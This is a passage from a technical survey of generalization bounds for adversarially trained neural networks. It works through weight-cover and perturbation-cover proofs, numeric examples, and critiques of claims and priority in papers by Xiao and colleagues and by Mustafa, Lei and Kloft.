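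Dudley's integral, which the paper's proof does not use, would again remove the logarithm but enlarge the constant. The worst-case scores have a ζ-cover with at most (6R/ζ)^(m(d+1)) members, so the integral gives Rad ≤ 20R√(m(d + 1)/n). This bound is larger than the single-cover bound until n reaches about 10¹⁷².

### The bound for a small network

Take d = 20 inputs, m = 50 hidden units and n = 10,000 examples, with a = ω = B = 1, Euclidean weights and an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1. Then R = 1.1 and the network has 1,050 weights.

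| Class | Method | Bound on Rad |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU unit, attacked | Linear formula | 0.0105 |
| 50 hidden units, no attack | Reduction to one unit | 0.020 |
| 50 hidden units, attacked | One cover of the weights | 1.29 |
| 50 hidden units, attacked | Dudley's integral | 7.1 |
| Any class with scores up to 1.1 | Size of the scores alone | 1.1 |

The general theorem gives a larger number than the trivial bound in the last row. Smaller weights or a weaker attack would not help, because both rows are proportional to R. The theorem beats the trivial bound only from about 14,000 examples, and a bound of R/10 takes about 1.9 million. (With log(36) as printed in the main text, the same calculation would give 0.68 and wrongly suggest that 10,000 examples are enough.)

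Almost all of the increase from 0.020 to 1.29 comes from the method, since an attack of radius 0.1 lengthens the inputs by only 10%. According to Xiao and colleagues, the bound is larger than the corresponding standard bound by a factor of √m. The formula also contains a factor of √d, which the paper calls unfortunate, along with the dependence on width.

### Finding the worst perturbation from the active units

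The second theorem starts from the attacker's problem for a ReLU network, which is to minimize y f(x′) over the ball of radius ε around x. Without bias vectors, the network scales with its input: f(tx′) = t f(x′) for every t ≥ 0. This implies that the attacker can always use the full radius if ‖x‖ₚ ≥ ε. Suppose the minimum occurs at a point x′ strictly inside the ball. This point isn't the origin, which lies on the boundary or outside. If y f(x′) were not zero, stretching or shrinking x′ slightly would lower it. So y f(x′) is zero, and it stays zero as x′ is scaled up until it reaches the boundary. The paper proves this with a longer argument and also covers inputs with ‖x‖ₚ < ε. For these, the attacker can still use the full radius if there are fewer hidden units than input coordinates. Otherwise, the origin may be the only minimizer.

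The direction of the attack depends on which hidden units are active at the worst input x′. Unit j is active if ⟨w_j, x′⟩ is positive and inactive if it is negative. Let v be the sum of u_j w_j over the active units. If ⟨w_j, x′⟩ is nonzero for every unit, the network is linear around x′ with weight vector v. An ℓ2 attacker then moves the input by −yεv/‖v‖₂, and the worst-case score is y⟨v, x⟩ − ε‖v‖₂, as for a linear classifier.

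Units at zero make the attack more complicated. The attacker first cancels the part of x that lies in the span of those units' weight vectors, then uses the rest of the radius to lower the score while keeping those units at zero. For example, let f(x) = ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂), with label +1, x = (0.3, 1) and radius 0.5.

- If both units stayed active, the attacker would subtract 0.354 from each coordinate. But this makes the first coordinate negative, so the assumption fails. The actual score at that point is 0.646.
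- If the first unit were inactive, the attacker would leave x₁ alone and subtract 0.5 from x₂. But then x₁ is still 0.3 and the unit is active. The score is 0.8.
- If the first unit is at zero, the attacker spends 0.3 on removing x₁. Since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5², this leaves 0.4 for x₂. The result is (0, 0.6), with score 0.6, which is the minimum.

The formula gives the attack only once the pattern is known, and finding it may require trying many patterns. For exponents strictly between 1 and ∞, the paper has a similar but less explicit condition. It does not cover ℓ∞, the attack in the CIFAR-10 example above.

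### A bound that replaces the width with two counts

Fix the weights of the network and sort the training examples into groups, so that two examples are in the same group if they produce the same pattern of active, inactive and zero units. Different weights can sort the sample differently. The theorem contains two numbers: Π\*, the largest number of groups that any choice of weights produces, and C\*, the number of different ways in which the class can sort the sample. For attack exponents strictly between 1 and ∞, and a sample with ‖xᵢ‖ₚ ≥ ε throughout, the bound is of order

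(aωD(B + ε)/√n) · C\* √Π\*.

Suppose again that no unit is at zero. Within one group, the attacked network behaves like an attacked linear classifier with weight vector v, and ‖v‖ᵣ ≤ aω because v is a weighted sum of hidden vectors. By the linear bound, a group of n_t examples therefore contributes at most a constant times √n_t/n. Over Π groups, these bounds sum to at most the same constant times √(Π/n), with equality when the groups are the same size, and this gives the factor √Π\*. The factor C\* appears because the sorting depends on the weights, and the proof adds the bounds for all possible sortings instead of taking the largest.

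The proof has a gap when some units are at zero, because it uses one perturbation for each group. In the example above, the inputs (0.3, 1) and (0.14, 1) produce the same pattern, with the first unit at zero and the second active, but their worst perturbations are (−0.3, −0.4) and (−0.14, −0.48). The proof therefore needs the further assumption that no unit is at zero at any worst input.

Xiao and colleagues describe the result as independent of the width under additional assumptions. The width is absent from the formula, but C\* and Π\* can be enormous, and they do not bound C\*. If all hidden units have the same weight vector, the network splits the examples by a single hyperplane through the origin. In two dimensions, such a hyperplane can split n points in general position in n ways. If ε is too small to change the possible splits, C\* is at least n, and the bound grows like √n. With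 d = 20 and n = 10,000, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁸ splits. A concentration argument could replace the factor C\* with an added term of order R√(ln C\*/n), which is far smaller, but it would not change Π\*.

The paper bounds Π\* using an idea from classical learning theory. A set of hidden units is adversarially shattered if, for every subset of it, some training example has exactly that subset active at its worst perturbation. If no set of more than t units can be shattered and no unit is ever at zero, the number of patterns is at most the number of ways to choose t or fewer of the m units. For fixed t, this grows like mᵗ instead of 2ᵐ.

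The paper bounds t only for an ℓ2 attack on hidden units with orthogonal weight vectors and output weights equal to 1. In the Euclidean case, if each vector has length at least w_min and their matrix has Frobenius norm at most τ, the limit is

t ≤ 4τ²B²/(ε²w_min²).

The paper's claim that Π\* can be as small as m to a power of order 1/ε² follows from this. The proof assumes that orthogonal weight vectors keep every unit away from zero, but the example with (0.3, 1) shows that they do not. Even if that condition is added as an assumption, the lemma's limit on t adds no information in the Euclidean case. The Frobenius norm of t orthogonal vectors of length at least w_min is at least √t·w_min, so the assumptions alone give t ≤ τ²/w_min². Because B ≥ ε, the lemma's limit is at least four times larger. It can add information only when the weights and inputs are measured in other norms.

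Inputs barely longer than ε can shatter any number of orthonormal units. To activate a chosen set of k units, an input x needs the same component, slightly more than ε/√k, along each of their vectors and a tiny negative component along the others. The attack subtracts ε/√k from each of the k components and leaves them all positive. For the empty set, an input of length ε with only negative components works. With d = 20, twenty units produce 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, so each of 10,000 training examples can have its own. Then Π\* = n, the factor √(Π\*/n) is 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A sample with few patterns could still have a small bound, but one would have to establish that for the whole weight class, not only for the trained network.

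### Why the patterns do not extend to deeper networks

The scaling argument applies to ReLU networks of any depth without bias vectors, so the attacker can still use the full radius. If the active units in every layer are fixed and no pre-activation is zero, the network is again linear in x′, and the attack again points along a single weight vector.

The treatment of units at zero does not extend to a second hidden layer. In the first hidden layer, a unit at zero imposes one linear equation on x′, ⟨w_j, x′⟩ = 0, which is the same wherever x′ is. A second-layer unit might receive ρ(x₁) − ρ(x₂), which is zero on the half-line where x₁ = x₂ > 0 and also on the entire quadrant where neither coordinate is positive. The set of inputs that put the unit at zero therefore changes shape with the activation pattern of the first layer, and the attacker has no fixed set of weight vectors whose span it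 can cancel.

The paper's condition for the minimum also relies on having one hidden layer. It splits the score into a sum over units with positive output weights, which is convex in x′, and a sum over units with negative output weights, which is concave. A second-layer unit such as ρ(ρ(x₁) − ρ(x₂)) is neither convex nor concave. With x₁ = 1, its output is 1 for x₂ ≤ 0, falls to 0 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1, and remains 0 for larger x₂, so it has a concave bend at x₂ = 0 and a convex bend at x₂ = 1.

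*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* describes closed forms for the optimal attack as intractable beyond two layers. The general theorem extends more easily to deeper networks because its proof needs only the norm of the worst input, not its position or the activation pattern there. The deep-network bound based on the same idea does not contain √ln n, even for two layers.

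## Covering the weight matrices of a deep network

The general theorem's method of covering the weights of a network with one hidden layer also works for networks of any depth. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* uses such a cover to bound the adversarial loss of a ReLU network with L layers and one output.

Suppose the loss is φ(y f(x)), where φ is non-increasing and Λ-Lipschitz, and every W_j has Frobenius norm at most M_j. Let P = Σ m_j m_(j−1) be the number of weights, with m₀ = d. The theorem is

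Rad(H̃) ≤ (24Λ/√n) · B̃ · √(P ln(3L)) · M₁M₂⋯M_L.

The paper uses max{1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)}(max ‖xᵢ‖ₚ + ε) in place of B̃, and this quantity is never smaller than B̃. The paper also allows activations ρ other than ReLU if ρ(0) = 0, with an extra factor equal to the activation's Lipschitz constant raised to the power L − 1.

### The proof, step by step

Let R = B̃M₁M₂⋯M_L. No network in the class can give a perturbed training input a score above R in absolute value.

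1. *Put a finite grid on each weight ball.* For each layer, choose finitely many matrices of Frobenius norm at most M_j such that every allowed W_j lies within δ_j of one of them. By the volume estimate, (3M_j/δ_j)^(m_j m_(j−1)) matrices are enough. Given a network f, let f̂ be the network built from the nearest grid matrices Ŵ_j.

2. *Move to a common input.* By the comparison lemma, each training example has an allowed perturbed input x̄ at which the ordinary losses of f and f̂ differ by at least as much as their adversarial losses do. The adversarial losses therefore differ by at most Λ|f(x̄) − f̂(x̄)|.

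3. *Swap the matrices one layer at a time.* Let g_j be the network that has grid matrices in its first j layers and the original matrices in the rest, so that g₀ = f and g_L = f̂. The networks g_(j−1) and g_j differ only in layer j, and both feed that layer the same vector z, whose length is at most B̃M₁⋯M_(j−1). Replacing W_j by Ŵ_j changes the layer's output by at most δ_j‖z‖. The later layers stretch this change by at most M_(j+1)⋯M_L. Hence

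   |g_(j−1)(x̄) − g_j(x̄)| ≤ R δ_j/M_j,

   and adding up the L swaps gives |f(x̄) − f̂(x̄)| ≤ R Σ δ_j/M_j.

4. *Share the error among the layers.* To make the total error in the loss at most ζ, set δ_j = ζM_j/(LΛR). Each layer then contributes at most ζ/L.

5. *Count.* With this spacing, 3M_j/δ_j equals 3LΛR/ζ in every layer. Multiplying the sizes of the grids gives

   ln N(ζ) ≤ P ln(3LΛR/ζ).

6. *Integrate.* The network with all weights zero belongs to the class. By the comparison lemma, every adversarial loss lies within ΛR of that network's, so half the diameter of H̃ is at most ΛR. Dudley's integral with α = 0 and ζ = ΛRt gives

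   Rad(H̃) ≤ 12ΛR √(P/n) ∫ √(ln(3L/t)) dt ≤ 12ΛR √( P(ln(3L) + 1)/n ),

   where t runs from 0 to 1 and the second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Since ln(3L) + 1 is less than 4 ln(3L), this is at most the bound in the theorem.

The printed proof differs slightly in step 6. It assumes that some member of H̃ is identically zero and compares every loss with that one. This doubles the estimate of the diameter, so the proof ends with a constant of 48, although the theorem has 24. Comparing with the zero network instead gives 24 and makes the assumption unnecessary.

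The comparison lemma affects step 3 only through x̄, which stays fixed during all L swaps. The proof doesn't need the worst inputs of the mixed networks g₁, …, g_(L−1), so it avoids the difficulty with layer peeling, where removing a layer changed the attack. The rest of the calculation is close to the one Bartlett and colleagues used for the ordinary loss, except that δ_j‖z‖ bounds the error for every z.

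Without the lemma, one might try the triangle inequality. For one-dimensional linear classifiers with weights w₁ and w₂ and worst inputs x₁\* and x₂\*, it gives

|w₁x₁\* − w₂x₂\*| ≤ |w₁ − w₂||x₁\*| + |w₂||x₁\* − x₂\*|.

The last term can be as large as 2Mε no matter how close the weights are. An early version of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* points out that this argument therefore gives no cover finer than 2Mε, so the bound on the complexity would keep a term that does not vanish as n grows.

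The bound in Step 3 can be loose, as a network with one weight per layer shows. Let f(x) = 0.9ρ(0.8x) with M₁ = M₂ = 1, and suppose the nearest grid weights are 0.75 for the first layer and 1 for the second. At x̄ = B̃ = 1.1, the score is 0.792. It falls to 0.7425 after the first swap and rises to 0.825 after the second. Step 3 bounds these changes by 0.055 and 0.11, or 0.165 in total, but the score changes by only 0.033 overall because the two changes partly cancel. The proof can't rely on this cancellation because it must hold for every network in the class.

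Only the relative spacing δ_j/M_j affects the error. This fits a symmetry of ReLU networks, in which halving W₁ and doubling W₂ changes neither the function nor the product of the norms.

The equal shares in step 4 are simple but not optimal. A fine cover of a layer with many weights needs many points, so that layer should get more of the error. The smallest cover of this kind gives layer j a share equal to its fraction of the weights, q_j = m_j m_(j−1)/P. This replaces ln L in step 5 with the entropy −Σ q_j ln q_j, which equals ln L when all layers have the same number of weights and is smaller otherwise. Depth affects the bound through this entropy, P and the product of the norms.

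### A network with 88,500 weights

Consider a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, a plausible size for sorting 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits into two groups. It has 78,400 + 10,000 + 100 = 88,500 weights. Let n = 60,000, Λ = 1 and M_j = 1 for every layer. Let the inputs have length at most 1 and the ℓ2 attack have radius 0.1, so that B̃ = 1.1.

| Calculation | Bound on Rad(H̃) |
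|---|---|
| The theorem as stated | 47.5 |
| Step 6 before the final simplification | 28.7 |
| The same, with error shared by layer size | 25.1 |
| One cover and Massart's lemma | 5.2 |
| Only the fact that the loss is between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |

The theorem's bound is about 95 times the trivial one. It falls to 1 at about 1.4 × 10⁸ examples and to 0.5, where it starts to be informative, at about 5.4 × 10⁸. As with one hidden layer, a single cover gives a tighter bound than Dudley's integral at realistic sample sizes, but that bound still takes about 8.7 million examples to reach 0.5.

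The size of the cover explains these numbers. At ζ = 0.1, the count in step 5 is 99 to the power 88,500. Its natural logarithm is about 407,000, and the bound from Massart's lemma depends on the ratio of this logarithm to n = 60,000. With more weights than examples, the ratio stays above 1 for any ζ small enough to be useful.

The example also assumes small norms, which make the bound smaller. The entries of a first-layer matrix with Frobenius norm 1 have a root mean square of about 0.0036. If all three norms were 2 instead, the bound would be eight times larger.

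The attack accounts for only 4.3 of the 47.5, since with ε = 0 the theorem gives 43.2 for the ordinary loss of the same networks. Depth isn't the main cause either, because the bound is also loose for a linear classifier. With 784 inputs, the sharper form in step 6 gives 2.2, while the formula for the worst-case score of a linear classifier gives (1 + 0.05)/√60,000 ≈ 0.0043, about 500 times less. The weight cover gave a good bound in the earlier example with a single weight, but in 784 dimensions it covers each coordinate separately, and each one increases the bound.

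### Other norms and low rank

The proof requires only that multiplying by W_j lengthens a vector by at most a factor of ‖W_j‖, and that the ReLU does not increase distances in the vector norm used. The volume estimate in step 1 holds for any norm.

The spectral norm meets these conditions, so if the spectral norm of W_j is at most s_j,

Rad(H̃) ≤ (24Λ/√n) · B̃ · √(P ln(3L)) · s₁s₂⋯s_L.

*Bridging the Gap* restates the weight cover in this form, with the operator norm measuring the distance between matrices. There is no reason to prefer the Frobenius version, because every matrix with Frobenius norm at most M_j also has spectral norm at most M_j, so the spectral theorem with s_j = M_j gives the same bound for a larger class. For a particular network, the spectral bound can be much smaller. Suppose that in the example above both hidden-layer matrices have 100 singular values equal to 1 and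 the output vector has length 1. The matrices then have spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10, which gives a spectral bound of 47.5 and a Frobenius bound of 4,750.

For the (1,∞) norm, the largest ℓ1 norm of a row, vectors have to be measured by their largest coordinate. The printed proof covers each row separately with (3M_j/δ_j)^(m_(j−1)) vectors. A layer has m_j rows, so the count per layer is the same as before, and so is the rest of the proof. With M_j now bounding the (1,∞) norm, the result is

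Rad(H̃) ≤ (24Λ/√n) · (max ‖xᵢ‖ₚ + ε) · √(P ln(3L)) · M₁M₂⋯M_L.

The printed statement omits Λ, but the proof needs it. The input size no longer contains a power of d. For CIFAR-10 images under the usual ℓ∞ attack, this size is at most 1.03, compared with a Euclidean length of 29.5 for the typical image considered earlier. The (1,∞) bound is therefore tighter than the spectral bound if its product of norms is less than about 29 times the spectral product. Matrices whose rows have only a few nonzero entries could meet this condition. When the entries are spread out, the ℓ1 norm of a row can exceed its Euclidean length by a factor of up to √m_(j−1), and these factors multiply over the layers. In the paper's experiments with VGG networks, the product of the (1,∞) norms was larger than even the product of the Frobenius norms.

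Low rank can reduce the number of parameters to cover. A matrix of rank at most r with spectral norm at most s can be written as a product UV, where U has r columns, V has r rows and both have spectral norm at most √s. Covering U and V separately to within δ/(2√s) covers the product to within δ. This takes at most (6s/δ)^(r(m_j + m_(j−1))) pairs, so the exponent is r(m_j + m_(j−1)) instead of m_j m_(j−1).

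If the two hidden-layer matrices in the example have rank at most 10, the exponent falls from 88,500 to 10,940 and the bound in step 6 falls from 28.7 to 11.1, which is still far too large. For the first layer, factoring the matrix saves parameters only if its rank is at most 88.

The 2022 preprint of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* remarks that the ranks of the layers can replace the widths in the spectral bound. Taken literally, this substitution counts too few parameters, because a cover of the rank-one 100 × 784 matrices still has to approximate a direction in 784 dimensions.

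The rank must also be small for every network in the class, but trained matrices are at best close to low rank. Suppose every W_j lies within spectral distance τ_j of its best rank-r approximation. Replacing each W_j with this approximation before covering adds ΛR Σ τ_j/s_j to the bound. With τ_j = 0.1 in both hidden layers of the example, this term is 0.22, and more data does not reduce it.

### Comparison with earlier bounds

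For two layers, the theorem gives a bound of order R√(P/n), where P = m(d + 1). The general theorem in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* gives a bound of order R√(P ln n/n), and *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* calls the new bound strictly better.

This is correct for the growth rate in n, but the improvement comes entirely from Dudley's integral, because with L = 2 the cover in step 5 is the same size as the older one. For the small network considered earlier, with 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10,000 examples, the older bound was 1.29, while the new theorem as stated gives 11.5. The new bound would be smaller than the older one only beyond about 10⁴⁴⁷ examples.

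That comparison uses the same value of R for both theorems, but the theorems define R with different norms. The older theorem has R = aωB̃, where a bounds the ℓ1 norm of the output weights and ω bounds the length of each hidden unit's weight vector. If all output weights have the same size and all hidden vectors have the same length, a is √m times the Euclidean norm of the output weights, and ω is the Frobenius norm of the hidden matrix divided by √m. The factors of √m cancel, so the two values of R are equal. If one hidden vector is much longer than the others and the output weights are spread evenly, the older R is larger by a factor of up to √m. If only one output weight is nonzero and the hidden vectors have equal lengths, the older R is smaller by a factor of √m.

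For deeper networks the natural comparison is with bounds for the ordinary loss. The paper summarizes its own result as

O( (B + ε) h √(L ln L) M₁⋯M_L/√n ),

where h is the largest width, counting the input. This form replaces √P by h√L, which can be much larger. In the example h√L is 1,358, while √P is 297.

The preprint concludes that the new bound depends less on depth and more on width than the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues. It assumes their bound is at least of order B√(L³h) M₁⋯M_L/√n. If so, ignoring constants and other logarithms, the new bound would be smaller for networks of width 512 with more than about 44 layers. But this assumption fails for some matrices. If every W_j has a single nonzero entry, its spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms are equal, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues depends on the width only through a logarithm.

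Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) give a bound for the ordinary loss that uses the same Frobenius norms and has no width factor. It is of order B√L M₁⋯M_L/√n, or about 0.007 in the example, ignoring the constant. The journal version of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* calls its own bound "qualitatively comparable" to bounds in similar settings. Both bounds fall like 1/√n and contain a product of norms, but the extra factor in the example runs into the thousands. *Bridging the Gap*, which has the same first author, Xiao, places the adversarial bound among those that are "notably looser compared to their standard counterparts".

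### Which deep bound came first

The journal version of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* claims the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft had already published a bound for the adversarial loss of deep networks in July 2022, before the paper's preprint appeared in November 2022. The journal received the paper in April 2023 and published it in June 2026.

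In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues call their own bound the first and place the work of Mustafa and colleagues after it. By publication date, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft came first. The order Xiao and colleagues give can be right only if the weight-cover bound was circulating some months before the preprint. The journal version repeats the claim to be first and does not cite the paper by Mustafa, Lei and Kloft.

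The 2022 preprint also made the broader claim that its result was the first bound on the robust generalization gap of deep networks. Whether it was first depends on what counts as a bound. Earlier work had addressed the same gap using the VC dimension, the largest number of points a class can label in every possible way. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* discusses three such results. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) bound the gap by versions of the VC dimension adapted to attacks, but they do not show how to compute these for neural networks. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour obtain a computable bound, since the ordinary VC dimension of a network can be bounded using its number of weights. But their bound requires the attacker to choose from a finite list of k perturbations, and it grows with k. An ℓp ball contains infinitely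 many perturbations, so their theorem does not apply to it directly.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft approximate the infinite set of perturbations in the ball with a finite set. They can then apply covering bounds for the ordinary loss to the perturbed training inputs, without covering the weight matrices.

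## Covering the set of perturbations

With a finite list of perturbations, a cover has to be accurate only at inputs known before anyone chooses a network, so covers built from the data are usable again. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) develops this method.

### Replacing the ball by a finite list

Let h(x + v, y) be the ordinary loss at the perturbation v. Suppose that for every network in the class this loss is λ-Lipschitz in v, meaning it changes by at most λ‖v − v′‖ between perturbations v and v′. The construction has four steps.

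1. Choose a perturbation cover: a finite list V of allowed perturbations such that every allowed perturbation lies within ζ/(2λ) of one in V.
2. Form the extended sample, which contains every training input shifted by every element of V. It has n|V| points, where |V| is the number of perturbations in the list.
3. Cover the ordinary losses on the extended sample. This means finding finitely many functions c such that every loss h in the class is within ζ/2 of some c at all n|V| points.
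4. For each c, let c̃(xᵢ, yᵢ) be the largest value of c over the shifted copies of xᵢ.

The functions c̃ form a ζ-cover of the adversarial loss class. To see this, let h_V(xᵢ, yᵢ) be the largest value of h over the shifted copies of xᵢ. The worst perturbation in the whole ball lies within ζ/(2λ) of a listed one, so h_V is at most ζ/2 below the adversarial loss, and it never exceeds that loss. Both h_V and c̃ are maxima over the same list, so by the comparison lemma they differ by at most ζ/2. Therefore c̃ differs from the adversarial loss by at most ζ.

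For example, suppose the attacker can move one coordinate by up to 0.5 in either direction, λ = 2 and ζ = 0.2. The list must come within 0.05 of every allowed value, and the ten values −0.45, −0.35, …, 0.45 meet this requirement. The largest loss among these ten attacks is at most 0.1 below the true maximum. If the attacker can move d coordinates independently and λ refers to the largest coordinate of v, the same spacing gives 10ᵈ perturbations.

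Step 3 measures distance by the largest difference over all points. Dudley's integral needs only the root mean square, but a small root mean square error can still leave a large error in the maximum in step 4. Suppose V has a million elements, and c is wrong by 1 at one copy of each training image and exact at the others. The root mean square error over the extended sample is 0.001, but if c is highest at the copy where it is wrong, the maximum can be wrong by 1 on every image.

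*Bridging the Gap* (Xiao et al.) restates the inequality with an ℓ2 norm that sums squares without averaging. This version is true if V is fine enough, but it is of little use because the standard covering lemma for that norm gives a bound that grows with the sum of the squared lengths of all the inputs. Using a million copies of each image would multiply the resulting complexity bound by a thousand.

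### Why exponentially many perturbations are affordable

For linear functions, the logarithm of the covering number in the largest-difference norm grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Zhang proved this in 2002. As Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) restate the theorem in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, weight vectors of length at most M and n points of length at most B satisfy

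ln N∞(ζ) ≤ (36M²B²/ζ²) log₂(8MBn/ζ + 6n + 1).

Ledent and colleagues call Zhang's proof obscure, but a short greedy argument gives a bound of the same kind. To approximate a weight vector w, start with ŵ = 0. As long as the scores of w and ŵ differ by more than ζ at some point xᵢ, add or subtract (ζ/B²)xᵢ, whichever brings the two scores closer. Each correction lowers ‖w − ŵ‖² by at least ζ²/B². This squared distance is at most M² at the start, so the procedure stops after at most M²B²/ζ² corrections. Each correction is one of 2n possibilities, so

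ln N∞(ζ) ≤ (M²B²/ζ²) ln(2n + 1).

The procedure builds ŵ from the data points, so these must be fixed in advance. The extended sample meets this requirement, whereas a network's worst inputs do not, because they depend on the network. Using the extended sample replaces n by n|V| and B by B̃, and the number of options available to the attack affects the bound only through ln|V|.

For CIFAR-10, d = 3072 and n = 50,000. A perturbation cover with a million steps per coordinate, which is about what an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 requires when λ = 320 and ζ = 1/50,000, has 10^18,432 elements. A complexity bound contains the square root of the logarithm of the number of elements, and √(d ln 10⁶) is about 206. For the original sample, √(ln 50,000) is about 3.3, so the attack increases this term by a factor of about 63. A grid with a thousand times more steps per coordinate would raise 206 only to 252.

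### The general theorem and linear classifiers

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and let N∞(ζ/2) be the covering number of the ordinary losses on the extended sample for radius ζ. The theorem of Mustafa and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

Risk(f) ≤ Risk_n(f) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + inf over α > 0 of { 8α + (24/√n) ∫ √(ln N∞(ζ/2)) dζ },

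with ζ running from α to 1. The extended sample changes inside the integral, since a smaller ζ requires a finer perturbation cover.

Their first application is a linear classifier with K classes and a weight matrix W of Frobenius norm at most M, under an ℓ∞ attack. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The loss is 1 for a margin of 0 or less, falls linearly and reaches 0 at margin γ. If every row of W has ℓ1 norm at most ω, a perturbation v changes each score by at most ω‖v‖∞, which gives λ = 2ω/γ. Choosing α = 1/n, they obtain

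Risk(f) ≤ Risk_n(f) + 8/n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + (C M B̃/(γ√n)) · Q,

Q = ln n · √ln( 4⌈8MB̃n/γ + 1⌉ · nK · (12εωn/γ)ᵈ + 1 ).

C is an absolute constant that the paper does not specify. The factor MB̃/(γ√n) is the usual one for linear classifiers, with perturbed inputs in place of clean ones. The ln n in Q comes from cutting off Dudley's integral at 1/n. The power of d is the size of the perturbation cover at that finest radius. The number of classes appears only inside the logarithm.

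The formula needs a small correction for very weak attacks. As ε goes to 0, the power and Q both go to 0, which would imply that an ordinary linear classifier has almost no generalization gap, whatever its weights. The volume estimate for the size of V holds only when the ball is at least as large as the required resolution. A single perturbation covers any smaller ball, so the power should be replaced by 1 whenever it is less than 1.

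For linear classifiers, the method gives a bound with an unnecessary √d factor from the size of the ball. Bounds based on the exact formula for the worst-case score avoid this factor, because with that formula the attack can be handled as if it had a single perturbation. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge this and judge the older linear bounds better when K < √d.

### The bound for deep networks

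A fixed list of inputs also makes it possible to cover a deep network layer by layer, because the procedure of Bartlett and colleagues can start from the extended sample instead of the clean inputs.

Ledent and colleagues supply the cover for one layer in the largest-difference norm. They apply Zhang's theorem to each unit separately. If unit i has a weight vector of length βᵢ and its output may be wrong by ζᵢ, the logarithm of the cover's size is proportional to Σ βᵢ²/ζᵢ². For a fixed total Σ ζᵢ² = ζ², the best choice makes ζᵢ² proportional to βᵢ, and the sum becomes (Σ βᵢ)²/ζ². This is why the (2,1) norm, Σ βᵢ, enters the bound. A second, small cover handles the fact that the individual lengths βᵢ are unknown. For a layer with (2,1) norm at most b, m units and n inputs of length at most B, the result is

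ln N∞(ζ) ≤ (64b²B²/ζ²) log₂( (8bB/ζ + 7) mn ).

To state the deep bound, let s_j and b_j bound the spectral and (2,1) norms of W_j for j < L. For the last layer, let s_L bound the length of the longest row and b_L the Frobenius norm. Let ω bound the (1,∞) norm of W₁, and let m̄ be the largest width. For an ℓ∞ attack and the same margin loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

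Risk(f) ≤ Risk_n(f) + 8/n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + (C L B̃/(γ√n)) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · √(Σ b_j²/s_j²) · Q,

Q = ln n · √ln( (C₁B̃Γn/γ + C₂m̄) · n · (6ελn)ᵈ + 1 ).

- C, C₁ and C₂ are absolute constants.
- Γ is the largest value of s₁⋯s_L b_j m_j/s_j over the layers. It enters only through the logarithm.
- λ = (2/γ) ω√m₁ s₂⋯s_L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the perturbation. The first layer turns a change of ‖v‖∞ in the input into a change of length at most ω√m₁‖v‖∞, the later layers stretch it by at most s₂⋯s_L, and the margin loss contributes 2/γ.

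For weak attacks, the power of d must again be set to at least 1. The printed version differs from this one in two places. Its assumptions bound a plain 2-norm of each W_j, but the covering lemma in the appendix requires the (2,1) norm, which can exceed the Frobenius norm by a factor of √m_j. It also has an extra 1/γ inside the power of d that the proof does not need.

The factor L in front of the bound comes partly from a simplification. Ledent and colleagues first divide the error optimally among the layers, which gives (Σ (b_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2), and then replace this with the simpler L√(Σ b_j²/s_j²). The two are equal if b_j/s_j is the same in every layer, but the simpler form is almost L times larger if one layer dominates. The adversarial part of the proof does not require the simpler form.

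The number of weights does not appear in the bound. The bound depends on the widths through logarithms and the norms, which usually grow with width. It has √d and a logarithm of m where the older general theorem for one hidden layer had a factor of about √(md).

### Other attacks and other models

The dimension d in Q is the number of parameters the attacker controls, which need not be the number of pixels. Mustafa and colleagues allow an attack to be any function A(x, v) that produces the altered input, provided the loss is Lipschitz in v. Their main example rotates or shears an image. A 2 × 2 matrix v determines where each pixel of the new image comes from, and interpolation supplies the values at positions between pixels. In the largest-coordinate norm, the altered image is Lipschitz in v with constant at most 4√d‖x‖₁. That constant is large, but it enters the bound only through a logarithm,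 and the exponent in Q drops from d to 4.

The table gives √ln(n|V|) for n = 50,000, with a million steps for each continuous parameter.

| Attack | Perturbations in the cover | √ln(n\|V\|) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.3 |
| Choice among 20 fixed alterations | 20 | 3.7 |
| Linear change of pixel positions | 10²⁴ | 8.1 |
| ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 | 10^18,432 | 206 |

In the second row the list is already finite, so no Lipschitz condition is necessary.

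The proof for spatial attacks assumes that the altered image has at most four times the Euclidean norm of the original. This is true of rotations and shears, but the set of matrices in the theorem also includes magnifications. If an image is black except for a bright corner, enlarging that corner fivefold in each direction multiplies the norm by about five. Either excluding such matrices or letting B̃ bound the norms of the altered images directly would avoid this problem.

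Mustafa and colleagues present this as the first generalization bound for an attack that is not an ℓp perturbation. Weight covers can handle such attacks too, since the comparison lemma allows any compact set of altered inputs. But a weight cover has the same size for twenty fixed alterations as for a ball in 3072 dimensions, so the resulting bound does not improve when the attacker has few options.

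The theorem also applies to any other model with a known covering bound in the largest-difference norm, provided there is a Lipschitz constant for the attack. Mustafa and colleagues mention kernel methods as an example. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) takes the same approach to a regularised version of the adversarial loss, bounding its covering number by that of the ordinary losses over the perturbation set.

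### Faster rates when the training loss is small

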